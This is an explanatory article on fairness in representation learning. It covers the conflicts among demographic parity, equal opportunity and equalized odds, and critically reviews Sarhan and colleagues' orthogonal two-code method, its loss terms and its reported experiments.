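# Fairness through orthogonal representation subspaces: separating a target from a sensitive attribute, and the limits of the separation

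## What is a fair representation, and which fairness criteria can it satisfy?

A fair representation is a recoding of data about people. A program can use it to predict something useful, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, but nobody can use it to work out the person's gender, race or another characteristic on which the prediction should not depend. The idea comes from algorithmic fairness, a branch of machine learning that grew as lenders, employers, hospitals and courts came to rely on statistical predictions about individuals. Those predictions are based on historical records, and *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) observed that a system that learns from such records will inherit their biases. One family of methods divides the representation into two parts at right angles to each other, predicts from the first, and puts the sensitive characteristic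 in the second.

The target, $Y$, is the label to be predicted. In lending, $Y = 1$ might mean that the borrower repays and $Y = 0$ that they default. The sensitive attribute, $S$, is the characteristic that should not matter. A neural network that predicts $Y$ usually works in two stages. An encoder turns each input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into a list of numbers called the representation, $Z$ (also called an embedding or latent code). A classifier then computes the prediction, $\hat{Y}$, from $Z$. Training adjusts both stages until the predictions match the known labels, without engineers deciding what each number in $Z$ stands for. Anything that helps with prediction can therefore end up in $Z$, including the sensitive attribute. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) show this in *FAIRSPLIT* with a network trained only to tell whether the person in a photograph was smiling.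 In its representation, the division between smiling and not smiling partly lined up with the division between women and men.

A list of ten numbers is a point in a ten-dimensional space. A subspace is a flat slice of that space through the origin, like a line or plane through the origin in three dimensions. The points whose last four numbers are zero form a six-dimensional subspace, and the points whose first six are zero form a four-dimensional one. These two subspaces are orthogonal, which means that any vector from one has an inner product of zero with any vector from the other. The inner product is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A designer could call the first the target subspace and the second the sensitive subspace, and give the classifier only the first. Orthogonal subspaces don't have to line up with the coordinates as these do. Even when the subspaces are orthogonal,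 the first six numbers may still carry information about gender, because the encoder computes all ten from the same application.

### Why deleting the column fails

The simpler remedy of removing the column that records gender or race before training fails because other columns stand in for the missing one. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such stand-ins redundant encodings. The motivating case in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) comes from a newspaper report on a credit card company that used a tracking network to choose which card to show first-time visitors to its website. The network had data on visitors' approximate income, where they shopped and whether they rented children's videos, and it sorted them into 66 market segments. Such a segment can steer members of a minority toward worse terms even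 if nobody has recorded their race. In redlining, an older example, a bank that scores applicants by neighborhood instead of income and credit history can refuse creditworthy members of a minority who live in relatively high-risk areas.

Deleting the sensitive attribute can also hurt the people it should protect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice, where women are usually less likely than men with comparable criminal records to go on to commit a violent offense. A risk score that ignores gender therefore overstates the danger that women pose and can encourage harsher decisions against them. Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions turned to gender-specific risk tools for this reason.

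### From purging the attribute to giving it a place of its own

Fair representation learning uses the sensitive attribute $S$ during training to shape the encoder. Zemel and colleagues represented each person by their probabilities of belonging to a small set of prototypes. Training balanced three goals: equal average probabilities for the two groups, faithful reconstruction of the original data, and accurate prediction of the target. They imagined that an impartial party would compute this representation and give a vendor, such as a bank, nothing else. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used a network that compresses each input into a code and then rebuilds the input from it. They supplied $S$ separately for the rebuilding, so that the code could leave it out, and their model assumed that the code and $S$ are independent. Information about $S$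 could still leak into the code when the target and $S$ were correlated, so they added a penalty (the maximum mean discrepancy) on differences between the two groups' codes. Adversarial methods train a second network to recover $S$ from the representation while training the encoder to prevent this. According to Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, these methods often perform well, but they sometimes fail to converge and need extra terms to stabilize them.

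All these methods try to remove sensitive information, whereas Sarhan and colleagues proposed redirecting it. Their encoder produces one code for the target and a second, orthogonal code for the sensitive attribute, and they hypothesized that the second code would draw sensitive information out of the first. Shkabrii and colleagues follow the same intuition and use a Sensitive Space to hold that information. Both methods still aim to make the target part independent of $S$. The second part is there only to help achieve this, and the classifier never uses it.

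### Three criteria and a loan example

Independence from $S$ is a property of the representation. Fairness criteria, in contrast, usually concern the decisions. The simplest of them, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), holds when two groups A and B receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B)$$

The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap. The true label $Y$ does not appear in the formula. Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that do use it. Equal opportunity holds when people who deserve the positive outcome have the same chance of getting it in either group:

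$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=B)$$

Each side is a true-positive rate (TPR), which in lending is the share of repayers who get a loan. Equalized odds adds the same condition for people with $Y = 0$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, S=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, S=B)$$

Each side is a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of defaulters who get a loan. Demographic parity means $\hat{Y}$ is independent of $S$, and equalized odds means $\hat{Y}$ is independent of $S$ among people with the same $Y$.

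Suppose that groups A and B have 100 loan applicants each, and that 60 people in A and 20 in B would repay. The base rates are then 60% and 20%, and the base-rate gap is 40 percentage points. The table compares four ways to lend.

| Lending rule | Loans to A / B | TPR in A / B | FPR in A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 60 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Forty loans to each group, repayers first | 40 / 40 | 67% / 100% | 0% / 25% |
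| Imperfect predictor with equal error rates | 52 / 24 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% |
| Lottery that picks 40% of everyone | 40 / 40 | 40% / 40% | 40% / 40% |

A perfect predictor lends to exactly those who will repay. It satisfies equalized odds but has a parity gap of 40 points. The second rule closes that gap by refusing 20 repayers in group A and lending to 20 people in group B who will default. Whenever base rates differ, parity requires at least a certain number of such errors. The second rule also breaks equal opportunity, since only two-thirds of repayers in group A get a loan, compared with all repayers in group B.

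### What independence guarantees

Assume now that an encoder has succeeded completely, so that $Z$ is statistically independent of $S$ and every value of $Z$ is as common in one group as in the other. A classifier that sees only $Z$ divides the possible representations into a region $R$ where its answer is yes and a remainder where its answer is no. It follows that

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A) = P(Z \in R \mid S=A) = P(Z \in R \mid S=B) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B)$$

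The middle step uses the independence of $Z$ and $S$, and the result is demographic parity. The argument holds for any classifier, regardless of how it works, who built it or what it predicts. This makes the arrangement with an impartial party and a vendor attractive, because even a vendor who wants to discriminate cannot produce a parity gap, provided the vendor has no other information about the applicants.

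The guarantee weakens gradually as $Z$ becomes more dependent on $S$. Dwork and colleagues measure the difference between two distributions by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the distance between the groups' distributions of $Z$ is at most 0.05, then their probabilities of falling in any region $R$ differ by at most 0.05, and any classifier on the representation has a parity gap of at most five percentage points. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* contains a similar bound in terms of the mutual information between $Z$ and $S$, which measures how much one reveals about the other.

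Matching the groups' averages does not guarantee equal selection rates. The prototype method of Zemel and colleagues equalizes only the average probability of each prototype across groups, so a linear classifier gives both groups the same average score. But suppose everyone in one group scores 0.55, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, yet a cut-off of 0.5 selects all of the first group and half of the second.

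Even perfect independence does not guarantee equalized odds, as the second lending rule in the table shows. Let its decision be the representation, with $Z = 1$ for the 40 people chosen in each group and $Z = 0$ for the other 60. This $Z$ is exactly independent of $S$. Among repayers, however, $Z = 1$ for 40 of the 60 in group A and for all 20 in group B, so a repayer with $Z = 0$ must belong to group A. Independence only requires that the distribution of $Z$ over repayers and defaulters together be the same in both groups. Since 60% of group A repays but only 20% of group B does, this can happen only if the distribution among repayers or among defaulters differs between the groups, or if $Z$ has the same distribution for repayers and defaulters.

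Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* that once a representation is independent of the sensitive attribute, any model trained on it will also be fair by demographic parity, equalized odds or group sufficiency. Only demographic parity follows. Group sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same rate of positive outcomes in both groups. Averaging those rates over a group's scores gives the group's base rate. If the score is also independent of $S$, both groups have the same distribution of scores and so must have the same base rate, which is impossible when the base rates are 60% and 20%. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) use this argument in *The Pokémon Theorem* to prove that no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency when base rates differ.

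Sarhan and colleagues also define fairness loosely, as $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, s)$, which means that once the input $x$ is known, the attribute makes no difference to the prediction. Read literally, this definition admits any classifier that does not take $S$ as a separate input, including one that relies heavily on proxies for $S$. Their other requirement, that the target code carry no information about $S$, is much stronger and does lead to demographic parity. Shkabrii and colleagues state that demographic parity and its refinements are their primary objectives, though they also report equal opportunity and equalized odds.

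A designer who wants equalized odds has to train with an objective that targets it. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) connected demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds to different adversarial objectives, and found that the choice of objective was crucial to the fairness of the resulting predictions.

### Why parity and equalized odds conflict

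Could a better method deliver both? For yes-or-no predictions a few lines of algebra rule it out, except in special cases. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the base rates and suppose that equalized odds holds, so that both groups share one TPR and one FPR. The rate of positive predictions in each group is made up of repayers who get a loan and defaulters who get one:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=A) = p_A \cdot TPR + (1-p_A) \cdot FPR$$

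$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=B) = p_B \cdot TPR + (1-p_B) \cdot FPR$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the parity gap:

$$\text{parity gap} = (p_A - p_B)(TPR - FPR)$$

For the third rule in the table, this comes to 40 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 28 points, which matches the 52 and 24 loans. The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, a repayer has no better chance of a loan than a defaulter, and this is how the lottery in the last row satisfies both criteria. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove the result in this form, and Matsui Smola and Smola prove a counterpart for representations. The formula also shows how severe the conflict is. When base rates differ by two points, equal error rates can cause a parity gap of at most two points, which few people would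 worry about.

Equal opportunity on its own is easier to combine with parity. In a hypothetical mortgage example, Bargh and colleagues consider 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. One of their classifiers selects 30% of each group and has a true-positive rate of 70% in each, so it satisfies both parity and equal opportunity. However, its false-positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young ones.

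Nor does the conflict disappear when both criteria hold only approximately. If the error rates differ between the groups, the same subtraction gives

$$\text{parity gap} = p_A(TPR_A - TPR_B) + (1-p_A)(FPR_A - FPR_B) + (p_A - p_B)(TPR_B - FPR_B)$$

Matsui Smola and Smola derive a limit from this relation. In either group, the difference between TPR and FPR, multiplied by the base-rate gap, can be no larger than the sum of the parity gap and the larger of the two error-rate gaps. If base rates are 40 points apart and a lender wants a TPR 70 points above the FPR, that sum must be at least 28 points. The lender can choose only how to divide it between the parity gap and the error-rate gaps. The third rule in the table puts all 28 points into the parity gap.

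Matsui Smola and Smola trace results of this kind to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once. The debate revived in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been labeled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. Both statements were true, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan soon proved that when base rates differ between groups, only a perfect score can be calibrated and have equal error rates.

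### The case for each criterion, and against it

No useful predictor can satisfy both criteria when base rates differ, and choosing between them is partly a moral decision. The best argument for demographic parity is that the labels may be untrustworthy. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes parity as suited to cases in which biased measurement has corrupted $Y$. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white Americans who commit the same offense are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor drug crimes, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that Black defendants pose. Dwork and colleagues mention a related philosophy behind affirmative action, that measured merit may miss potential people could not develop because they lacked access to resources. A predictor that reproduces a base-rate gap is hard to call fair if the gap results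 from injustice or bad measurement.

Parity also protects against some kinds of hostility. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up a tenth of the population. Nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, compared with one in ten of the majority. A lender has a seemingly reasonable policy of showing a modest loan offer to people with low scores and a better one to everyone else. Half the people who see the modest offer belong to the minority. A lender who dislikes the minority can replace that offer with an insulting message, which drives away nearly all of the minority but only a tenth of the majority. Parity prevents this by requiring that both groups see each message equally often.

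The main objection to parity is that it ignores real differences in the target. Hardt and colleagues object that it rules out even the perfect predictor, which they think is hardly discriminatory because it matches what actually happens. They add that parity does not constrain who is selected within each group. A bank could accept well-qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, perhaps without ill will if it had little data about the second group. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failures will justify discrimination later. I don't expect an encoder to prevent this kind of harm merely because its output is independent of $S$. In the loan example, the second rule meets parity exactly, but 20 of its 40 loans to group B end in default.

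Hardt and colleagues argue for equal opportunity, meaning that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. Both of their criteria allow the perfect predictor. They also reward accuracy, because a lender who predicts badly for one group bears more of the cost and so has a reason to collect better data about that group. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), unequal error rates may also lead to differences between groups in who applies for a job and who invests in the skills for it. A qualified person who expects a wrongful rejection has less reason to do either.

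Error-rate criteria need reliable labels, but even perfect labels leave a problem that Corbett-Davies and Goel call infra-marginality. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, their error rates will differ even if the lender estimates every individual's risk correctly. Suppose the base rates are the same as before. In group A, 50 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 30% chance, for a total of 60 expected repayers. In group B, 20 people have a 60% chance and 80 have a 10% chance, for a total of 20. A lender who knows these chances exactly and lends to everyone above 50% would lend to 45 of the 60 expected repayers in group A (75%) and 12 of the 20 in group B (60%). To equalize the odds, the lender could turn away ten people in group A who each have a 90% chance of repaying. Both groups would then have a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, but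 nobody in group B would be better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to treat people of similar risk alike, using the most accurate estimates available, and accept that this will generally violate both parity and equalized odds.

In practice, the choice of criterion often depends on the available data. Bargh and colleagues, of the research center of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, note that parity is the only one of these criteria that an auditor can check without true labels. Dutch auditors have used an equivalent measure to examine checks on students who received government grants, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends it for assessing risk profiling. The institute's framework does not explicitly mention false-positive or false-negative rates. Bargh and colleagues advise auditors to find out, or at least estimate, whether base rates differ before relying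 on parity, because a system can satisfy it while making far more mistakes about one group than about the other. Matsui Smola and Smola suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice, where a false positive can mean that someone who would not have reoffended stays in jail.

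## How does a network learn orthogonal target and sensitive subspaces?

Sarhan and colleagues presented their two-code method at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. Training optimizes the target code to predict $Y$, penalizes any information about $S$ in it, and pushes the two codes toward orthogonality.

### One encoder, two codes, two classifiers

An input $x$, such as a loan application, first passes through shared layers, and the network then splits into two branches. The target branch computes the target code $Z_T$, from which a target classifier predicts $Y$. The sensitive branch computes the sensitive code $Z_S$, from which a sensitive classifier predicts $S$.

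For every coordinate of a code, a branch outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network draws the coordinate from the normal distribution with those values. Variational autoencoders, the family of networks that Louizos and colleagues used, work the same way. This sampling lets training compare each code's distribution with one fixed in advance. Both codes have the same length, so the sensitive classifier can accept $Z_T$ as well as $Z_S$. Each code has two numbers for tabular data, 100 for photographs of faces and 128 for pictures of objects.

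### The losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Sarhan and colleagues write all their losses with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. The target loss and the sensitive loss compare the true labels with the probabilities that the two classifiers assign:

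$$L_T = KL\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, q(y \mid Z_T)\big) \qquad L_S = KL\big(p(s \mid x) \,\|\, q(s \mid Z_S)\big)$$

If a borrower repaid and the target classifier gave repayment a probability of 0.8, the target loss for that borrower is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22. With a probability of 0.2, the loss would be about 1.61.

The entropy loss is meant to keep $S$ out of the target code. It gives $Z_T$ to the sensitive classifier and compares the answer with the uniform distribution $U$, in which every value of $S$ is equally likely:

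$$L_E = KL\big(q(s \mid Z_T) \,\|\, U\big)$$

With two groups, a 50/50 prediction has a loss of 0 and a 90/10 prediction has a loss of 0.37. The name comes from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest for the uniform distribution.

The idea for this loss comes from *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019). Earlier adversarial methods trained the encoder to lower the probability a second network gave the correct value of $S$. Roy and Boddeti object that this ignores the probabilities of the other values. Suppose $S$ has three values and the first is correct. The predictions (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the correct value the same probability, but the first prediction still carries information about $S$. Roy and Boddeti also studied a toy version in which each network had a single weight. With the target predictor's weight held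 at zero, the earlier method circled its solution without reaching it, while the entropy version converged.

The last two losses compare each code with a fixed normal distribution, its prior. In the two-dimensional case, the target prior has its mean at [1, 0] and the sensitive prior at [0, 1], and both have a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. The inner product of the two means is zero. For a prior mean $m$, the penalty on the target code works out as

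$$L_{Z_T} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \left[ (\mu_i - m_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2 \right]$$

and $L_{Z_S}$ has the same form. A target code with mean [1, 0] and standard deviations of 1 costs nothing, and one with mean [3, 0] costs 2. Both priors also treat coordinates as independent of one another, which encourages the separate numbers within a code to record separate things. Sarhan and colleagues call this property disentanglement.

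The full objective is

$$J = L_T + L_S + \lambda_E L_E + \lambda_{OD}\,(L_{Z_T} + L_{Z_S})$$

The weight $\lambda_{OD}$ has to be small. If every target code matched its prior exactly, all inputs would have the same distribution of codes and the classifier could not tell repayers from defaulters. *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations (supplementary material)*, by Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, reports starting values between 0.01 and 0.063 for $\lambda_{OD}$, depending on the dataset, and between 0.1 and 1 for $\lambda_E$.

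Each loss adjusts only some parts of the network:

| Loss | Shared layers | Target branch | Sensitive branch | Target classifier | Sensitive classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, $L_T$ | yes | yes | | yes | |
| Sensitive, $L_S$ | | | yes | | yes |
| Entropy, $L_E$ | yes | yes | | | yes |
| Target prior, $L_{Z_T}$ | yes | yes | | | |
| Sensitive prior, $L_{Z_S}$ | yes | | yes | | |

In every round of training, the network computes the means and standard deviations for both codes, draws the codes, and runs the classifiers. The program then calculates the five losses, rescales the weights $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_{OD}$ according to a schedule, and adds the weighted losses to get $J$. It adjusts all the parameters together to reduce $J$. On most datasets the schedule raised both weights as training went on, but on the Adult income data it lowered $\lambda_{OD}$.

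### What pushes the attribute out of the target code

Given the table, it is hard to see how the sensitive code could directly remove information about $S$ from the target code, as Sarhan and colleagues hoped it would. The gradient of the sensitive loss does not reach the shared layers, so training $Z_S$ to predict gender does not push gender out of $Z_T$. The target prior limits all information in $Z_T$, useful or not, and only the entropy loss specifically penalizes gender there.

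The entropy loss depends on a classifier trained to predict gender from $Z_S$. If $Z_T$ encodes gender in the same form, the classifier will detect it and training will remove it. If $Z_T$ encodes gender in a different form, the classifier may output 50/50 even though a new classifier trained on $Z_T$ could easily predict gender. Roy and Boddeti avoid this problem by training their classifier on the same representation from which they want to remove the sensitive attribute, and by using the entropy loss to update only the encoder.

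In the objective as Sarhan and colleagues write it, the entropy loss also updates the sensitive classifier. The classifier can then lower the loss by predicting 50/50 for codes near [1, 0] and staying accurate for codes near [0, 1], even if $Z_T$ keeps all its sensitive information. The priors make this easier by drawing the two codes toward different regions.

The codes are also only approximately orthogonal, because the right angle is between the prior means, not between the codes of any particular person. For example, an applicant could have a target mean of [1.5, 0.5] and a sensitive mean of [0.5, 1.5]. The inner product of these means is 1.5 rather than 0, yet their distance from the prior means adds only 0.25 to each penalty, which the small weight $\lambda_{OD}$ reduces further. Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that even exact orthogonality would not make the codes independent.

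*On Fairness of Medical Image Classification with Multiple Sensitive Attributes* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the approach to chest X-rays and found two practical difficulties. Shared layers risk letting sensitive-attribute features into the target prediction, so the team trained two separate encoders. But the coordinates of separate encoders may not line up, in which case a zero inner product between a target code and a sensitive code means little.

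### Assumptions behind the objective

The fairness condition that Sarhan and colleagues state, $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, s)$, allows predictions to rely on proxies for $S$, so outcomes can still differ widely between groups. Suppose a lender looks only at neighborhood and approves 80% of applicants from the north side of a city and 20% from the south side, whatever their group. If three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B live in the north, the lender approves 65% of A and 35% of B, a demographic parity gap of 30 points.

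The same condition appears again in the derivation of the objective. It lets Sarhan and colleagues write the joint probability of the two labels as a product:

$$p(y, s \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(s \mid x)$$

This factorization assumes that $Y$ and $S$ are independent among people with the same $x$. The assumption is harmless for pictures of objects, because a photograph of a dog is enough to determine both that the object is living and that it is a dog. It can fail for records about people. In the criminal justice example of Corbett-Davies and Goel, gender still helps to predict violent offending once the criminal record is known. Deng and colleagues use the same factorization for patients.

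Sarhan and colleagues then require the two codes to share no information, which conflicts with accurate prediction whenever $Y$ and $S$ are related. If $Y$ can be predicted without error from $Z_T$, and $S$ from $Z_S$, the codes must share at least as much information as the labels do. In one of the experiments, $S$ is the kind of object in a picture and $Y$ is whether the object is living. The kind of object determines whether it is living, so the labels share all the information in $Y$, which is 0.97 bits, and codes that predict both labels without error must share at least that much. Sarhan and colleagues call the independence assumption "over-optimistic" but keep it as a description of what a fair model should look like. Their plot of the sensitive code for these pictures shows that the code kept some information about the target.

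The target code must also make $p(s \mid Z_T)$ uniform, but no code can do this when one group is larger than the other, because the probabilities must average to each group's share of the population. In the Adult data, the more common gender makes up 67% of the records, so a target code that reveals nothing about gender leaves the probabilities at 67/33, with an entropy loss of 0.059.

The damage depends on how the classifier learns. Roy and Boddeti prove that for a fixed encoder, the best possible classifier reports the true probabilities $p(s \mid Z)$. With such a classifier, the average entropy loss is

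$$\ln m - H(S \mid Z)$$

where $m$ is the number of groups and $H(S \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $S$ that remains once the code is known. This is lowest when the code reveals nothing, even if the groups are unequal. The loss then never reaches zero, but it still pushes the encoder the right way. (Roy and Boddeti also state that the best encoder makes the classifier's answer uniform when $S$ and $Y$ are independent, which can be true only for groups of equal size.) In the version by Sarhan and colleagues, the loss also pushes the classifier toward 50/50, so its answer need not match the true probabilities and a low loss says less about the code.

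### The experiments of 2020

Sarhan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including German credit and Adult, which both use gender as the sensitive attribute. The German credit data describe 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes, and the target is good or bad credit risk. The Adult data describe 45,222 people by 14 attributes, and the target is whether they earn more than $50,000 a year.

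The other three are image tasks that raise no fairness question. In Extended YaleB, the network identifies which of 38 people is in a photograph, and the "sensitive" attribute is the direction of the light, one of five. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures sorted into 10 and 100 classes. As in Roy and Boddeti, the target for CIFAR-10 is whether the object is living or non-living, and for CIFAR-100 it is one of 20 broad categories such as fish or trees. The specific class, such as dog or truck, is the attribute to hide.

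After training, Sarhan and colleagues froze the network and trained a probe, a new classifier with the same design as the sensitive classifier, to recover $S$ from $Z_T$. They compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value of $S$. The table gives the figures from the supplement, in percent.

| Dataset | Target: constant guess | Target: baseline | Target: two codes | Sensitive: constant guess | Sensitive: baseline | Sensitive: two codes |
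|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.00 | 97.75 | 97.25 | 10.00 | 23.44 | 19.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.00 | 71.99 | 70.74 | 1.00 | 30.69 | 14.47 |
| YaleB | 2.60 | 78.00 | 89.23 | 50.56 | 96.00 | 52.92 |
| Adult | 75.00 | 85.00 | 85.20 | 67.00 | 84.00 | 68.26 |
| German | 71.00 | 87.00 | 77.00 | 69.00 | 80.00 | 71.00 |

At first sight the CIFAR-10 result looks poor, since the probe still does almost twice as well as a constant guess. But the target gives away much of the answer. CIFAR-10 has six living classes and four non-living ones, all equally common. Someone who knows only that an object is living can guess its class correctly one time in six, and for a non-living object one time in four. Overall this comes to

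$$0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.20$$

or 20%. Each of the 20 categories in CIFAR-100 contains five classes, so knowing the category also gives 20%. Roy and Boddeti describe the ideal as perfect target accuracy with the probe at 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, but no representation can achieve that.

The networks do not predict the target perfectly, so the fair baseline is a little lower. Randomly guessing a class within the target that the two-code network predicts would be right about 19.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 14.1% on CIFAR-100. The probes scored 19.07% and 14.47%, so they found almost nothing beyond the target itself. This is a large improvement on CIFAR-100, where ordinary training left about 16 points of extra leakage. On CIFAR-10 there were only about four points to remove. The CIFAR-10 probe also did slightly worse than the guessing rule, which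 suggests that it missed some of what the code contained.

The advantage over earlier methods was small. On CIFAR-100, the best earlier result at a similar target accuracy was 14.84%, from the adversarial method of Xie and colleagues (2017), and the entropy method of Roy and Boddeti had 16.43%. The supplement gives one figure per method without error bars, so the lead of a third of a percentage point may be due to chance.

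On YaleB, target accuracy was 11 points higher than the baseline, a logistic regression. Lighting only interferes with recognizing a face, so a network that ignores it can recognize faces better. A probe predicted the light direction from the code with 52.92% accuracy. Sarhan and colleagues rank this as the best result, above Roy and Boddeti's 40%, because it is closest to the 50.56% scored by always guessing the most common direction. But the 190 training photographs apparently cover the 38 people and five light directions evenly, while one direction makes up half of the 1,096 test photographs. A probe trained on the even set cannot learn which direction will be common in the test. With no information about the lighting, random guessing would score 20%, so I would not treat 52.92% as evidence that the code hides the lighting almost completely.

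The Adult result, 68.26% against a constant guess of 67%, is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a plain variational autoencoder with no mechanism for hiding gender scored 66% in the same comparison. The codes for Adult and German have only two numbers, which leaves little room for unneeded information. Some of the drop from the baseline's 84% may come from that compression. Roy and Boddeti's method leaked less on Adult, at 65.5%, with slightly lower target accuracy. A score below 67% means only that the probe did worse than a constant guess.

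On the German data, the method hid gender well, but target accuracy fell from 87% to 77%, only six points above a constant guess. Roy and Boddeti had reported 86.33% target accuracy, with the probe predicting gender at 72.7%. The two-code method's target accuracy was therefore more than nine points lower than theirs, while its probe accuracy was 1.7 points lower. Sarhan and colleagues suggest that the small dataset and a strong dependence between gender and credit risk caused the loss.

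Later work has improved on several of these results. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, also use two codes but train a separate adversarial classifier on each. Their focal entropy replaces the uniform distribution with one that concentrates on the classes most easily confused with the correct one. They report 82% target accuracy on CIFAR-100 with probe accuracy of 16%, and 90% on YaleB with probe accuracy of 20%. On Adult and German, their settings reduce focal entropy to the uniform version, so the problem of unequal groups remains. Their probe scored 62% on Adult, again below a constant guess.

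### Which parts of the method mattered

To find out what each component contributed, Sarhan and colleagues trained versions of the network with parts of the objective removed or changed. One version had the entropy loss but no priors, and another had the orthogonal priors but no entropy loss. A third had both, but gave the two codes the same prior mean, so the means were not orthogonal. The simplest version kept only the target and sensitive losses, which amounts to training one network on two tasks.

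On most datasets, combining the entropy loss with the orthogonal priors reduced leakage noticeably more than plain two-task training, but neither did so alone. On CIFAR-10, however, the orthogonal priors without the entropy loss hid the class better than the full method, but lowered target accuracy by 0.26 points. Sarhan and colleagues explain the general pattern by arguing that orthogonality does not enforce independence, so the entropy loss is also needed.

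The comparison somewhat favors the full method because Sarhan and colleagues tuned the settings with all the components in place, then reused them for the reduced versions. The entropy loss alone might have done better with its own tuned weight. On Adult, leakage varied with $\lambda_{OD}$ and with the schedules for both weights, while target accuracy was steadier, so anyone who uses the method has to train probes repeatedly to find settings that work.

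Plain two-task training leaked less than the baseline on three of the five datasets. Sarhan and colleagues conclude that adding a sensitive classifier is enough to hide some information from the target classifier, but their equations do not support this explanation. Without the entropy loss and the priors, nothing on the sensitive side of the network can change the shared layers or the target branch, so $Z_T$ should be the same with or without the sensitive classifier. The difference could come from the randomness of the codes, since the baseline was deterministic, from chance variation between runs, or from an implementation in which the sensitive loss did reach the shared layers.

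### Leakage and fairness gaps

Although the paper is about fairness, its experiments measure only leakage and target accuracy, not the demographic parity gap or group differences in true-positive or false-positive rates. Low leakage against every possible classifier would imply a small parity gap, but testing one probe with two hidden layers cannot establish that leakage is low against all of them.

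Sarhan and colleagues report results by group only in the supplement, where they compare overall target accuracy with accuracy for the disadvantaged group. On Adult, the full method's accuracy was 85.20% overall and 81.57% for that group, a difference of 3.6 points, compared with 3.9 points for two-task training. On German, the difference fell from 5.4 to 4.6 points. These improvements are small, and groups with similar accuracy can have very different errors. For example, a lender whose only errors are wrongly rejecting 10% of one group and wrongly accepting 10% of another is equally accurate for both.

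Deng and colleagues later measured the gaps that the paper left out. They compared the two-code method with others at predicting pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. They selected patients so that the condition was about 12 points more common in some groups than in others, then found the largest difference in error rates between any two subgroups defined by race, sex and age. This difference was 22.4 points with ordinary training, 17.7 with the two-code method, 13.0 with an adversarial method and 10.7 with the method that Deng and colleagues proposed. The two-code method lost little accuracy. Its AUC, the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, was 0.856, compared with 0.863 for ordinary training.

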